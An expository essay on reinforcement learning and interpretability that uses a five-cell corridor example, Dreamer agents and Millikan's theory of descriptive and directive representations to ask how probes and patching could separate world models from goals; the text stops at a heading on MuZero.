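# World models and goal inputs in reinforcement learning as test cases for telling descriptive from directive representations

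## Reinforcement-learning agents, their models and their goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward, a number that its designer attaches to outcomes. Some designers give the agent a world model, a learned component that predicts what follows from an action, and supply its goal separately. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of trained neural networks, has tools meant to find world models and goals inside a network. If an agent's design shows where its world model and goal are, can these tools find them there? And what would success or failure imply about agents whose designers did not build in a world model or a separate goal?

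An agent built with a known split between world model and goal can serve as a reference case for telling descriptive representations from directive ones, much as a sample of known composition is used to check a laboratory instrument. A fused policy is trained end to end without a separate component for either, so its construction doesn't show which of its representations are descriptive and which are directive. The distinction is also philosophical, since a prediction is at fault when it fails to match the world, whereas a goal calls for the world to change. Discussing it first requires the basic concepts of reinforcement learning.

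### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, which includes everything about the present that is relevant to the future, and it picks an action a. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The agent picks actions according to its policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Everything here except the policy belongs to the environment. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise this imbalance, arguing that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent.

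In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are *left* and *right*. Each action moves the agent one cell, unless an end wall blocks it and it stays where it is. Entering the goal cell brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move brings 0. The goal is at cell 4.

The agent's task is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay:

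G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ below 1, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends, and an early reward counts for more than a late one. In the corridor, γ is 0.9.

The value function V is the return to expect from a state, and the Q-value is the return to expect from a state and a first action:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, then follow π]

Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

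E stands for the average over whatever is left to chance. In the corridor, with the best policy, nothing is. From cell 3 a single move earns the reward, so the value of cell 3 is 1. Cell 2 is two moves away, and its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Cell 1 comes to 0.81 and cell 0 to 0.729. In general a cell d moves from the goal has value γ^(d−1). (Some authors write γ^d for the same kind of maze, a difference of indexing that leaves the ranking of the cells alone.)

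| Cell | Q of *left* | Q of *right* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

Cell 4 has no row because the episode ends when the agent reaches it. No further reward is possible from there, so its value is 0. The cell next to the goal therefore has the highest value in the corridor, and someone who tries to find the goal by looking for high values could pick the wrong cell.

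The numbers in the table hang together through Bellman's equation, which the values of the best policy satisfy:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]]

The value of a state is the highest total, across the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The calculation uses both the reward function and the transition rule and produces one number per state.

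The reward determines where the agent should end up, and the discount makes it better to get there sooner. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, has an example much like the corridor, a line of five cells in which the two end cells are terminal. At γ = 0, only the last step into the goal has a Q-value above zero. At γ = 1, every Q-value equals 1 because the agent can always get to the goal eventually, so the Q-values give no reason to prefer one direction over the other. The same holds in the corridor.

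Reward is also only one way of specifying a goal. The reward hypothesis, a founding idea of the field, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Abel and colleagues treat it as true only under certain conditions. If a goal is a set of preferences over outcomes, a reward function of the usual kind can capture it when the preferences obey five axioms, one of which requires that any two outcomes be comparable. Such a function therefore cannot express the view that justice and happiness have no common measure. This limit makes no practical difference for an agent in a corridor, but it is a reason to distinguish "reward" from "goal".

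The distinction between a reward function and a reward predictor matters more for interpretability. The reward function is outside the agent, in the training set-up. Some agents also contain a reward predictor, a learned component that estimates the immediate reward of a state or action. An agent can learn from reward without ever developing a reward predictor.

### Two ways to turn right

Suppose the agent is in cell 2 and has a map, meaning the transition rule of the corridor, and a note that the goal is cell 4. It can work out its move without ever having walked the corridor. On the map, moving *right* twice leads to cell 4, so the reward comes on the second move and the return is 0.9. Moving *left* first leads to cell 1, three moves from the goal, so the reward comes on the fourth move at the earliest and the return is at most 0.9³ = 0.729. The agent picks *right* because its return is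 higher.

Now take an agent with neither map nor note. It has a table with one entry for each cell and action, all of them 0 at the start, and it adjusts them by Q-learning. After each move from s to s′ with reward r, it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where η is a step size, here 1 for simplicity. If s′ is the goal cell, the episode has ended and the target is just r.

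In the first episode the agent starts in cell 0 and moves at random until it steps from cell 3 into cell 4, which sets Q(3, *right*) to 1. Its earlier moves changed nothing, because each went from one row of zeros to another. Suppose that in the later episodes it happens to walk straight to the right. In the second episode the move from cell 2 lands in a cell whose best entry is now 1, so Q(2, *right*) becomes 0.9. The third episode sets Q(1, *right*) to 0.81 and the fourth sets Q(0, *right*) to 0.729. The effect of the reward spreads back one cell per episode until the table yields *right* everywhere. *Reinforcement Learning* follows a messier run of the same kind on its own grid, with exploratory steps in both directions.

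In cell 2, the trained agent compares two numbers and makes the move with the larger one. No entry in its table records which cell a move leads to or marks cell 4 as the goal. An outsider who knew the reward and the discount might be able to work out part of the layout from the numbers, but the agent does not do this when it acts.

As long as the goal stays in the same place, the planner and the table make the same moves, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. If the goal moves to cell 0, the planner turns left as soon as it has a new note, using the old map, while the table keeps producing *right* until new experience has overwritten it.

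### Model-based, model-free and goal-conditioned learning

The agent with the table is model-free, meaning that it learns and acts without a world model. Model-based agents have one, which they usually learn from experience, whereas the corridor map was given to the agent. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two uses for a world model, which can be combined. An agent can use its model to act better, by searching through possible futures before each move, as the game-playing system MuZero does. It can also use the model to learn better, by generating synthetic experience on which to train a policy, as the Dreamer family of agents does.

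A model-based agent may have a world model and still choose its actions using a policy that does not run the model forward. The term "model-based" means only that a model played some part in learning or acting, so we cannot tell from it whether the model plays any part in a particular decision. Abel and colleagues list "model-based" and "model-free" among the terms the field struggles to define precisely, and they attribute this to the field's lack of a model of an agent.

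World models are useful in practice mainly because they let an agent learn more from each interaction with the environment, and model-free methods may need millions of interactions. *Reinforcement Learning* notes another advantage of planning at the moment of decision, which is that designers can train the model on data without rewards and then use it to pursue any reward function. The planner in the corridor works the same way, using one map with interchangeable notes. A model-free agent lacks this flexibility. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes its policy and values as tied to the reward it was trained on, which makes it hard to distinguish what the agent understands of the world from what it values.

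Methods on either side of this division can be goal-conditioned. In goal-conditioned learning, the designers give the policy a goal input g alongside the state, written π(a | s, g), and train it to pursue whichever goal they supply. The reward now depends on g; in the simplest version it is 1 when the agent reaches the state g and 0 otherwise. Values and Q-values also depend on g and are written V(s, g) and Q(s, a, g). The corridor therefore has one table of Q-values per goal cell. With g = 4 the table is the one above. With g = 0 it is the mirror image, and cells 1 to 4 have the values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. With g = 2, cells 0 and 1 have the values 0.9 and 1, and cells 3 and 4 have the values 1 and 0.9, so the values alone do not distinguish the left half of the corridor from the right.

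An agent can fill these tables without a map. A common method is hindsight relabelling, in which the learning algorithm treats the place where the agent ended an episode as if it had been the goal all along. A walk from cell 2 to cell 0 fails if the goal was cell 4, but it still shows how to reach cell 0. The resulting agent turns left or right depending on the goal it is given, as the planner does. It has a separate goal input but no separate world model, so a builder can point to the part that specifies the goal but not to a part that describes how the world works.

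### Probes, patching and steering

A table works for five cells, but camera images and the game of Go have far too many states to list. In such cases a neural network replaces the table and computes its output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance. Tools for studying them fall into two groups, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes for non-specialists. Observational techniques read the internal state without changing it, to show what a network represents. Interventional techniques change an activation and measure the effect on the output, to show what the network uses.

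A probe belongs to the observational group. It is a small predictor, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For example, a network might steer an agent through the corridor using a picture of it. The researcher runs the network on many pictures, records the activations of one layer, labels each record with the agent's cell, and trains the probe to predict the label. She then tests the probe on new pictures. If it does well, the activations carry the agent's position in a form that a simple predictor can extract, though the network may not use it. The quantity must also vary across the pictures. If the goal was cell 4 in every picture, a "goal probe" can score perfectly by always predicting 4, so its score is no evidence that the activations carry the goal.

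Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a network with those from another run. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, also uses the term for replacing activations with zeros, averages or random values. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) concentrates on the version with two real inputs that differ in one respect. In the corridor, a researcher could run a goal-conditioned network in cell 2 with goal 4, where it outputs *right*, and save its activations. She could then run it in cell 2 with goal 0, where it outputs *left*, but overwrite one layer with the saved activations. If the output changes to *right*, the activations from that layer were enough to restore the first output. Because the agent's cell is the same in both runs, the test can detect activations that depend on the goal but not those that depend only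 on position.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. If the run with goal 4 is the normal one, copying an activation from it into the goal-0 run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the goal-0 run into the normal run tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If two parts of the network each carry the goal and either is enough to produce the behaviour, overwriting one of them in the normal run changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the part plays no role.

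Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, turning h into h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the vector v. The vector is usually the difference between two sets of activations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network trained to find cheese in mazes, and computes a "cheese vector" as the difference between the network's activations on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it. This vector is then added or subtracted in later runs. In the corridor example, the equivalent vector is the activations for cell 2 with goal 4 minus those for cell 2 with goal 0. Patching inserts activations that the network produced on some input, whereas steering may create activations that no input would produce, particularly at large α. A change in behaviour may therefore come from pushing the network into a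 state that never occurs in ordinary use.

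## Representations that describe, direct, or do both

Suppose a probe decodes the number 4 from the activations of a network that steers an agent through the corridor. If cell 4 is the goal, these activations might record where the goal is, cause the agent to go there, or do both. The probe's score would be the same in each case. Philosophers use an example about groceries to explain this distinction between describing and directing.

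In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what someone has bought. If "eggs" is on the list but there are none in the bag, the shopper should go back for eggs if it is a shopping list, or cross out the word if it is an inventory. This difference in what ought to change is called direction of fit. Beliefs have the inventory's direction of fit, and desires have the shopping list's. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Ruth Garrett Millikan calls the inventory kind of representation descriptive and the shopping-list kind directive.

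The two lists could contain exactly the same words, so whether a list describes or directs depends on what people use it for. Millikan's definitions extend this idea to representations that nobody reads, such as states inside an animal.

### What a representation is for

Millikan's theory is a form of teleosemantics, which explains what a representation is about by its function. A thing's function here is the effect that explains why things of its type keep being reproduced. The eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping things out of the eye, even if most of its blinks are unnecessary, because that effect is why animals have the reflex. Since a thing can fail to perform its function, the theory allows for representations that are wrong.

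A representation also needs a producer that makes it and a consumer that uses it. Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of beavers, which splash the water with their tails to warn other beavers. Escaping helped the others only when danger was approaching, so the splash represents danger. The producer and consumer can be parts of one animal. Red-backed salamanders forage less when they detect certain odours from predators, chiefly garter snakes. The internal state behind this change represents a predator rather than an odour, because foraging less was useful only when a predator was around.

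This account does not require evolution. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* counts reinforcement learning and explicit design among the processes that can give a device a function, and its example is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Training could therefore give functions to parts of a neural network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents this as an attraction of teleosemantics, because function offers a way to separate the relations that fix content from accidental correlations, which a probe can also pick up.

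A drawback of classical versions of teleosemantics is that they make content depend on history. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, "Swampman" is physically indistinguishable from an ordinary person but has no past, so on these versions his inner states have no content. By the same reasoning, a network whose weights matched those of a trained network by chance would represent nothing. Someone who has only a network's weights is therefore missing part of what determines its content, whereas the builder of a reference case also knows how the network was trained.

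Millikan calls a representation directive when it has the function of guiding its users to produce its satisfaction condition, the state of affairs that would fulfil it. She compares such a representation to a blueprint. Desires are directive even though most may go unfulfilled and some, like the desire to square the circle, cannot be fulfilled.

She defines descriptive representations by a condition instead of an effect. The truth condition of a descriptive representation is what must hold for its users, when properly guided by it, to succeed by design rather than by luck. Her example is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. Someone might use this belief to stay dry or to work out whether Susan returned their umbrella, but both uses require an umbrella to be in the closet.

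In the corridor, the planner's map is descriptive, because a misplaced wall on it would make the planner's calculations wrong. The note that names cell 4 as the goal is directive. While the agent is still in cell 2, the note is unfulfilled but not false.

### The hen and the bee

Some representations fit both definitions. When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come and eat. The call's function is to bring them to the food, so it is directive, and its content is something like "come here and eat". But coming helps the chicks only if there is food, so the call is also descriptive, with content something like "there is food here now". Millikan calls such a representation pushmi-pullyu, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

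Millikan's example assumes that the hen's call leads straight to the chick's movement, without the chick first forming a belief that there is food over there, consulting a desire to eat, and concluding that it should go. The place where the hen finds food determines where the chick goes.

Millikan's second example is closer to the world models of reinforcement learning, because it involves a map. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the dance varies with the direction and distance of the nectar. Other bees then fly to it. Millikan cites evidence that the dance first causes them to mark the place on an inner map. She argues that this mark, though it looks purely descriptive, is pushmi-pullyu if the bee only ever uses it to fly to the place and collect nectar. The case for calling it directive would be weaker if the bee also used it for other purposes, for example as a landmark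 on other journeys.

Whether bees meet this condition is less clear than the example suggests. Millikan reports in a footnote that a bee ignores a dance that points to a place where it has learned from experience that there is a large body of water. Something in the bee apparently checks the dance against the rest of the map before it flies, so the dance does not lead quite directly to flight.

The example matters for interpretability even if real bees turn out to be more complicated. A researcher who finds something like a map inside a network has not yet shown that everything on it is purely descriptive. A mark for the cheese in a maze-solving network could be like the mark for nectar, used only to draw the agent towards the cheese.

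### Why a pushmi-pullyu representation is not two representations

Millikan rejects translating the hen's call as "there is food here, and come and eat it". *Why language really is not a communication system* reports the same point about vervet monkeys. Their leopard call reflects the presence of a leopard and prompts a specific escape response, but on this account it is not equivalent to a statement joined to a command.

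The reason is that a conjunction comes apart. Someone who accepts "the shop is open and you should buy milk" can forget about the milk and use the first half to decide to buy bread. If a chick could do the same, it could hold on to the information that there is food by the fence, ignore it while full, and use it later for some other purpose. Its inner state would then contain a separate description. A pushmi-pullyu representation has no half that its user can detach and put to work elsewhere. (An animal capable of inference might still use the whole representation as a step in its reasoning.)

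Purely descriptive and purely directive representations have the opposite limitation, because neither is useful alone. The belief about the umbrella does not by itself make anyone walk to the closet, but it does when combined with a desire to stay dry. Combined with a desire to know whether Susan has returned the umbrella, it leads to a conclusion rather than a walk. Similarly, the desire to stay dry does not guide someone who has no idea where to find an umbrella or a roof. Practical inference combines a representation of the facts with a representation of a goal to yield an action. Millikan concludes that an animal must be capable of practical inference before it can use either pure kind, so she regards pushmi-pullyu representations as more primitive than beliefs and desires and expects them to have evolved first.

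The planner in the corridor owes its flexibility to this extra machinery, which can combine the same map with any note. (Value functions are a hard case for the distinction, since a single number depends on both the reward and the layout.)

### Intentions

Millikan thinks human intentions, like some representations in simple animals, are probably pushmi-pullyu representations. An intention to go to the dentist on Tuesday has the function of getting me there. I also use it as information about Tuesday when someone invites me to lunch. She argues that if my brain already holds a representation of what I am going to do, it would be wasteful to evolve a second copy for planning.

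Intentions differ from the hen's call in two ways. With the call, behaviour changes to fit the environment, whereas with an intention, the description of the future changes to fit the goal. The call also has two different contents, one about food and one about what the chicks should do, while an intention's descriptive and directive contents are the same.

| Representation | What has to be true | What it should bring about |
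|---|---|---|
| Belief about the umbrella | The umbrella is in the closet | Nothing in particular |
| Desire to stay dry | Nothing in particular | I stay dry |
| Hen's food call | There is food here | The chicks come and eat |
| Bee's mark for nectar | There is nectar at that place | The bee flies there and collects it |
| Intention to see the dentist | I will see the dentist on Tuesday | I see the dentist on Tuesday |

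The distinction between descriptive and directive representations matters for agents that represent their own future. If a probe can read from a policy's activations where the agent will be in ten steps, those activations may be a forecast, a plan, or a single state that serves as both. The probe's accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because a plan that the agent carries out matches where the agent ends up, just as an accurate forecast does.

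### Does every representation do both?

The entries "nothing in particular" are where Artiga attacks. He argues that on Millikan's theory every representation comes out as pushmi-pullyu, including the beliefs and desires that she wants to treat as pure. In simplified form, the argument goes like this:

1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer with suitable functions.
2. For any such representation, there is some condition that explains how the consumer has succeeded in the past, and some effect that the representation should have on the consumer.
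3. The condition is the representation's descriptive content.
4. The effect is its directive content.
5. So, necessarily, every representation has both.

An order such as "Close the door!" then has descriptive content too, because people can carry it out only if there is an open door. The note in the corridor would likewise describe the corridor as containing a cell 4. Artiga finds this conclusion implausible, especially since it holds by necessity. He also objects that it removes what he takes to be the main reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations, which was that they might explain how pure beliefs and desires arose. If descriptive and directive content can never separate, the theory cannot explain this, and it has no advantage over what he calls the Simple Account, on which simple representations are only descriptive.

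The obvious response is to restrict step 4 to representations that trigger a fixed response, as the hen's call does. A belief can lead to many different actions, so perhaps it has no directive content. Artiga answers with a variation on the beavers. Suppose that after a splash some beavers hide, some run, some attack the intruder, some guard the burrow and some stop to think. The splash still represents danger, because danger made all of these responses useful. But working that out requires a definite set of responses that the splash should produce, and this set is enough for step 4. He adds that any other dividing line would have to be an objective property that explains why the contents differ. He thinks this will be hard to find, because Millikan sees a continuum from chemical messengers in the body to human thought and counts some sophisticated human states as pushmi-pullyu as well.

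The argument depends mostly on step 4. On Millikan's definition, a directive representation must guide its users to produce *its satisfaction condition*, so merely affecting them is not enough. The belief about the umbrella may lead me to fetch it, to leave it there or to draw a conclusion about Susan, depending on what I want. If we call the set of all these outcomes the belief's directive content, the resulting instruction amounts to "do whatever suits your desires, given where the umbrella is", and every belief would have an instruction of that form. Artiga allows that the directive content of such states might be much less determinate than that of a fixed trigger. It seems more natural to say that such states have no directive content, though this is partly a decision about how to use the word "content".

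Millikan published a comment on Artiga's paper in 2023, after noticing that other philosophers were treating his argument as definitive. She replies that the argument rests on misunderstandings of her position, and that his summary of teleosemantics omits central features of her theory that are incompatible with his conclusion.

A different reply, from 2020, does not depend on defending Millikan's theory of content. It holds that we should believe in pushmi-pullyu representations because they help explain how organisms fit their behaviour to a changing environment without intervening inference. That reason applies whichever theory of content is right, so if Millikan's theory conflicts with it, the theory needs revising. But on this reply, pushmi-pullyu representations have a clear role in primitive systems and little or none in human thought. The reply also suggests that a state which takes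 no part in inference is at best a borderline case of representation.

Neither side of this dispute denies that some states lead to action directly while others must first combine with another state. Artiga accepts that this difference matters in many respects and denies only that it affects content. Researchers can therefore apply the practical-inference criterion to a network without first settling the dispute.

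In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory argues that word embeddings, the vectors that neural networks use to stand for words, are pushmi-pullyu representations whose descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. If he is right, a representation that looks like only a summary of statistics can also have directive content. But if Artiga is right, teleosemantics may be unable to give any other result.

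### The handshake robot

A robot described at an artificial life conference is a good test of these definitions. Its designers gave it an expectation of how a handshake goes. When the robot shakes someone's hand, it revises this expectation by an amount set by a single parameter. At a low setting, the expectation hardly changes and the handshake is firm and forceful. The handshake becomes passive and weak at a high setting, where the robot revises the expectation completely.

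A simple rule shows how this could work. Let e be the height at which the robot expects the hands to be, x the height at which they are, and k the parameter, between 0 and 1. The robot first updates its expectation,

e ← e + k(x − e)

and then pushes the hands towards e with a force proportional to the remaining gap. Suppose e is 10 centimetres above the starting point and x is 6. With k = 0 the expectation stays at 10 and the robot pushes against the full gap of 4 centimetres. With k = 0.25 the expectation drops to 9, which leaves a gap of 3. With k = 1 it drops to 6 and the robot doesn't push at all.

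k measures which side changes when the expectation and the world disagree, whereas direction of fit concerns which side is at fault. So k is not itself the direction of fit, although it looks like a scale from desire at 0 to belief at 1. A shopkeeper may never correct his inventory, but it is still an inventory, with mistakes in it. Similarly, a robot with k = 0 might have a directive representation of a firm handshake or a description of handshakes that no evidence can correct, and it would move the same way in either case. To decide between these, we need to know what the expectation is for. If the designers wanted the robot to impose its own handshake, the expectation is directive. At k = 1 the expectation follows the other person's hand perfectly, but if nothing in the robot uses it, then on Millikan's theory it has no consumer and so represents nothing.

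Suppose the designers choose a middle setting because they want a handshake that leads a little and follows a little. The robot's expectation then has the function of guiding the arm, and the arm does its job properly only if the expectation is roughly right about what the other person will do. The expectation resembles an intention, since it has a single content that the robot both predicts and brings about. The robot uses the same record for the handshake it expects and the handshake it is trying to produce, so changing one would change the other.

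The expectation e has a partner of a sort in the sensed position x, since the force on the arm depends on both. At k = 0 the two vary independently, like the setting of a thermostat and the temperature of the room. As k rises, they become less independent, because each update makes e more like x. It is debatable whether subtracting one from the other counts as practical inference.

### Two questions about a network feature

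Interpretability researchers often identify features, which are patterns in a network's activations that seem to stand for something. The definitions suggest asking what would count as an error in a given feature. Suppose a feature in a maze-solving network is usually active when the cheese is in the top right corner. One day it is active when the cheese is elsewhere, and the agent heads for the top right. If the feature is descriptive, it is false, and the agent has gone to the wrong place because of bad information. If it is directive, the agent is doing what the feature directs it to do, and nothing is false. The behaviour fits both readings, so choosing between them depends on the feature's function, meaning what training selected it for. A component trained to predict the next observation has an explicit standard of error. For a feature inside a fused policy, the only standard is the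 reward that the whole network earned, and the feature may have both kinds of content, like the hen's call.

The definitions also suggest asking whether anything downstream combines the feature with a partner, meaning another element that varies separately. Asking whether the feature can be in error is not enough, because the bee's mark for nectar can be in error when there is no nectar, yet on Millikan's assumptions it has no partner. In the planner, the map's partner is the note. Experiments can look for a partner by changing one element while holding the other fixed.

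A representation may still both describe and direct if its partner merely switches a response on and off. Artiga, following Millikan, discusses a rat that presses a lever when a light comes on, but only if it is hungry. He still counts the rat's representation of the light as pushmi-pullyu, because the link between light and lever remains more or less automatic. Hunger determines only whether the rat presses the lever, whereas the note in the corridor determines which way the agent goes.

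## Which parts are separate in goal-conditioned agents, Dreamer and MuZero

The corridor planner has a map and a note, and nobody would confuse the two. When a neural network does the work, it is less obvious what it means for the world model and the goal to be separate. There are at least four possibilities, and an agent can have some of them without the others:

- Separate inputs: the goal enters through a channel of its own, so an experimenter can change it without changing the observation.
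- Separate modules: one set of weights predicts what will happen, and another set holds or processes the goal.
- Separate training signals: prediction errors shape the world model, and reward does not.
- Separate roles in choosing an action: at the moment of decision, the agent combines a forecast with something that ranks outcomes, and either can change while the other stays the same.

The planner has all four, provided it built its map without regard to reward. Separate roles matter most for telling descriptive from directive representations because the practical-inference criterion requires them.

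A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from their targets. The learning algorithm works backwards from the output to compute a gradient, which shows how to change each weight that contributed to the error. A latent state is the internal vector in which a network encodes the situation. If a reward predictor takes the latent state as input, an error in predicted reward changes both the predictor and the encoder that produced the latent state. Designers can prevent the change to the encoder with a stop-gradient, which makes the algorithm treat the latent state as a fixed input and go no further back.

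### Goal-conditioned agents

The 2011 system Horde had a separate value function for each of many goals and updated all of them from the same experience. What the agent learned while pursuing one goal therefore helped with the others, according to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the collection with a single network that takes the state and the goal as inputs and outputs V(s, g) or Q(s, a, g). Such a network can give useful values for goals absent from training, because similar goals tend to have similar values.

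The simplest design joins the state and the goal into one input vector. The first layer computes weighted sums over the whole vector, so it can mix the two. In the corridor, one such sum is g − s, the goal cell minus the agent's cell. The agent should go right when this number is positive and left when it is negative, so the network could pass on only this number and still act perfectly. If it did, a probe on the later layers could not reliably recover either the agent's cell or the goal, because g − s is 2 both in cell 2 with goal 4 and in cell 0 with goal 2.

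Schaul and colleagues also tested a two-stream design. One sub-network turns the state into a vector φ(s), another turns the goal into a vector ψ(g), and a simple function combines them, such as the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The state and the goal now have separate modules, but this does not settle what each module represents. For the corridor, one network of this kind could have

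φ(2) = (0.9, 1, 0, 1, 0.9) and ψ(4) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

Its state vector lists the value of cell 2 for each goal from 0 to 4, and its goal vector picks out the last entry. Another network could have

φ(2) = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and ψ(4) = (0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0)

Here the goal vector lists the value of every cell when the goal is 4, and the state vector picks out the entry for cell 2. Both networks give V(2, 4) = 0.9, and if we fill in the other values in the same way, they agree for every cell and goal. But one network stores what it has learned about the layout in its state stream, and the other stores it in its goal stream.

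Both streams learn from the same signal, the error in the value. Schaul and colleagues made training about ten times faster by splitting it into steps. They arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and found a vector for each state and each goal so that the dot products approximate the table. They then trained one stream to output the state vectors and the other to output the goal vectors. Even with this method, the state vectors come from a table of values for goals.

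When goals are themselves states, the state and goal streams can also share the weights of their first layers. In a maze of four rooms, Schaul and colleagues trained a network only on goals in three of the rooms, and the resulting agent could still reach goals in the fourth. The network had already been trained on that room's cells as states, and the shared features allowed that training to carry over to goals. However, sharing layers also makes the goal stream partly a state encoder.

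*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the usual set-up for goal-conditioned agents, in which the goal stays fixed for the whole episode. The goal has its own role in choosing actions, since a new goal redirects the agent, but the design has no component that predicts the next state and could combine with the goal.

### DreamerV3

DreamerV3 has such a component. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from robot control to the video game Minecraft. The agent's latent state has two parts, a memory h that carries over from step to step and a variable z that encodes the current observation using that memory.

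| Component | What it computes | Runs when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | z, from h and the observation | Yes |
| Sequence model | The next h, from h, z and the action | Yes |
| Dynamics predictor | A guess at z, from h alone | No |
| Reward predictor | The immediate reward, from h and z | No |
| Continuation predictor | Whether the episode goes on, from h and z | No |
| Decoder | A reconstruction of the observation, from h and z | No |
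| Critic | The return to expect, from h and z | No |
| Actor | The action, from h and z | Yes |

The components from the encoder to the decoder form the world model, which Hafner and colleagues call a recurrent state-space model. It learns from recordings of the agent's experience, with the loss

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred is the sum of the errors of the decoder, the reward predictor and the continuation predictor. L_dyn and L_rep both measure the gap between the dynamics predictor's prediction of z and the z that the encoder produces from the actual observation, but they place the stop-gradient differently. L_dyn trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder, whereas L_rep trains the encoder to produce latent states that are easier to predict.

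The reward predictor's error thus helps shape the latent state, so the training signals are not separate. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from reaching the latent state, and found that the agent's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. But the experiment measured scores, and a signal that adds little to the score could still clearly affect the latent state.

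The actor and the critic learn from imagined rollouts, which are sequences that the world model generates without the environment. A rollout starts from the latent state of a recorded moment. The actor picks an action, the sequence model and dynamics predictor supply the next latent state, and the reward predictor supplies a reward. This repeats for about 15 steps. The algorithm then works back from the end and computes a return for each step:

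R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}]

Here r_t is the predicted reward, v_t is the critic's estimate, and c_t is 0 if the episode ends and 1 if it continues. The discount γ is 0.997. The parameter λ, set to 0.95, controls how much the return depends on the rollout rather than the critic. The actor's loss makes an action more likely if its return exceeds the critic's estimate and less likely if it falls short.

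In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples its actions from the actor, a trained policy with no goal input. It does this "without lookahead planning", so it doesn't compare possible futures. Suppose we train DreamerV3 in the corridor with goal 4, then swap its reward predictor for one that predicts a reward at cell 0. The agent still goes right, because it doesn't use the reward predictor to choose actions. If we then train the actor on new imagined rollouts, it should learn to go left without any further steps in the real corridor. The reward predictor therefore works like the planner's note during training, but not when the agent chooses an action.

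The last step of this thought experiment assumes that the world model is a good enough simulator, which is doubtful in some games. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained new policies inside DreamerV3's frozen world model, and those policies did far worse than the original agent.

*When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds rollouts at decision time, but uses them to refine the latent state rather than to compare actions by their rewards.

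### Newer versions of Dreamer

*R2-Dreamer* (2026), *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) and *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) present variants that remove the decoder and instead train the latent state to match or predict features that the network itself extracts from the observations. *R2-Dreamer* still predicts rewards from the latent state, so its changes do not separate the world model from the goal.

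Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, come closer to separate training signals. Their agents first explore without a task, following rewards for things such as novelty, while a stop-gradient keeps the task's reward from changing the world model. In one experiment, a simulated walking robot explored this way, and new actors then learned to stand, walk and run inside the resulting model. Each new reward still required a new actor. The exploration rewards also indirectly influenced the world model, because they determined what experience it learned from.

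*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent with a goal input. Its dynamics model is a transformer, a network that passes information between vectors called tokens. Some tokens stand for video frames and actions, and others, called "agent tokens", receive the task. Information can flow from the other tokens to the agent tokens but not back, so the task cannot directly affect the predicted frames.

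Without this barrier, the model could learn to predict the next cell from the task and ignore the action. This could happen if the corridor agent nearly always moves right in recordings with the task "go to cell 4". The model's forecasts would then be wrong for any agent that moved left.

Dreamer 4 trains in three phases. In the first, the model learns to predict video. In the second, it keeps learning to predict video and also learns to predict the recorded actions and rewards, so rewards can adjust weights that the world model uses. In the third, the transformer stays frozen while a small policy network on top of it improves through imagined rollouts. This network then chooses the actions, as the actor does in DreamerV3.

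### MuZero

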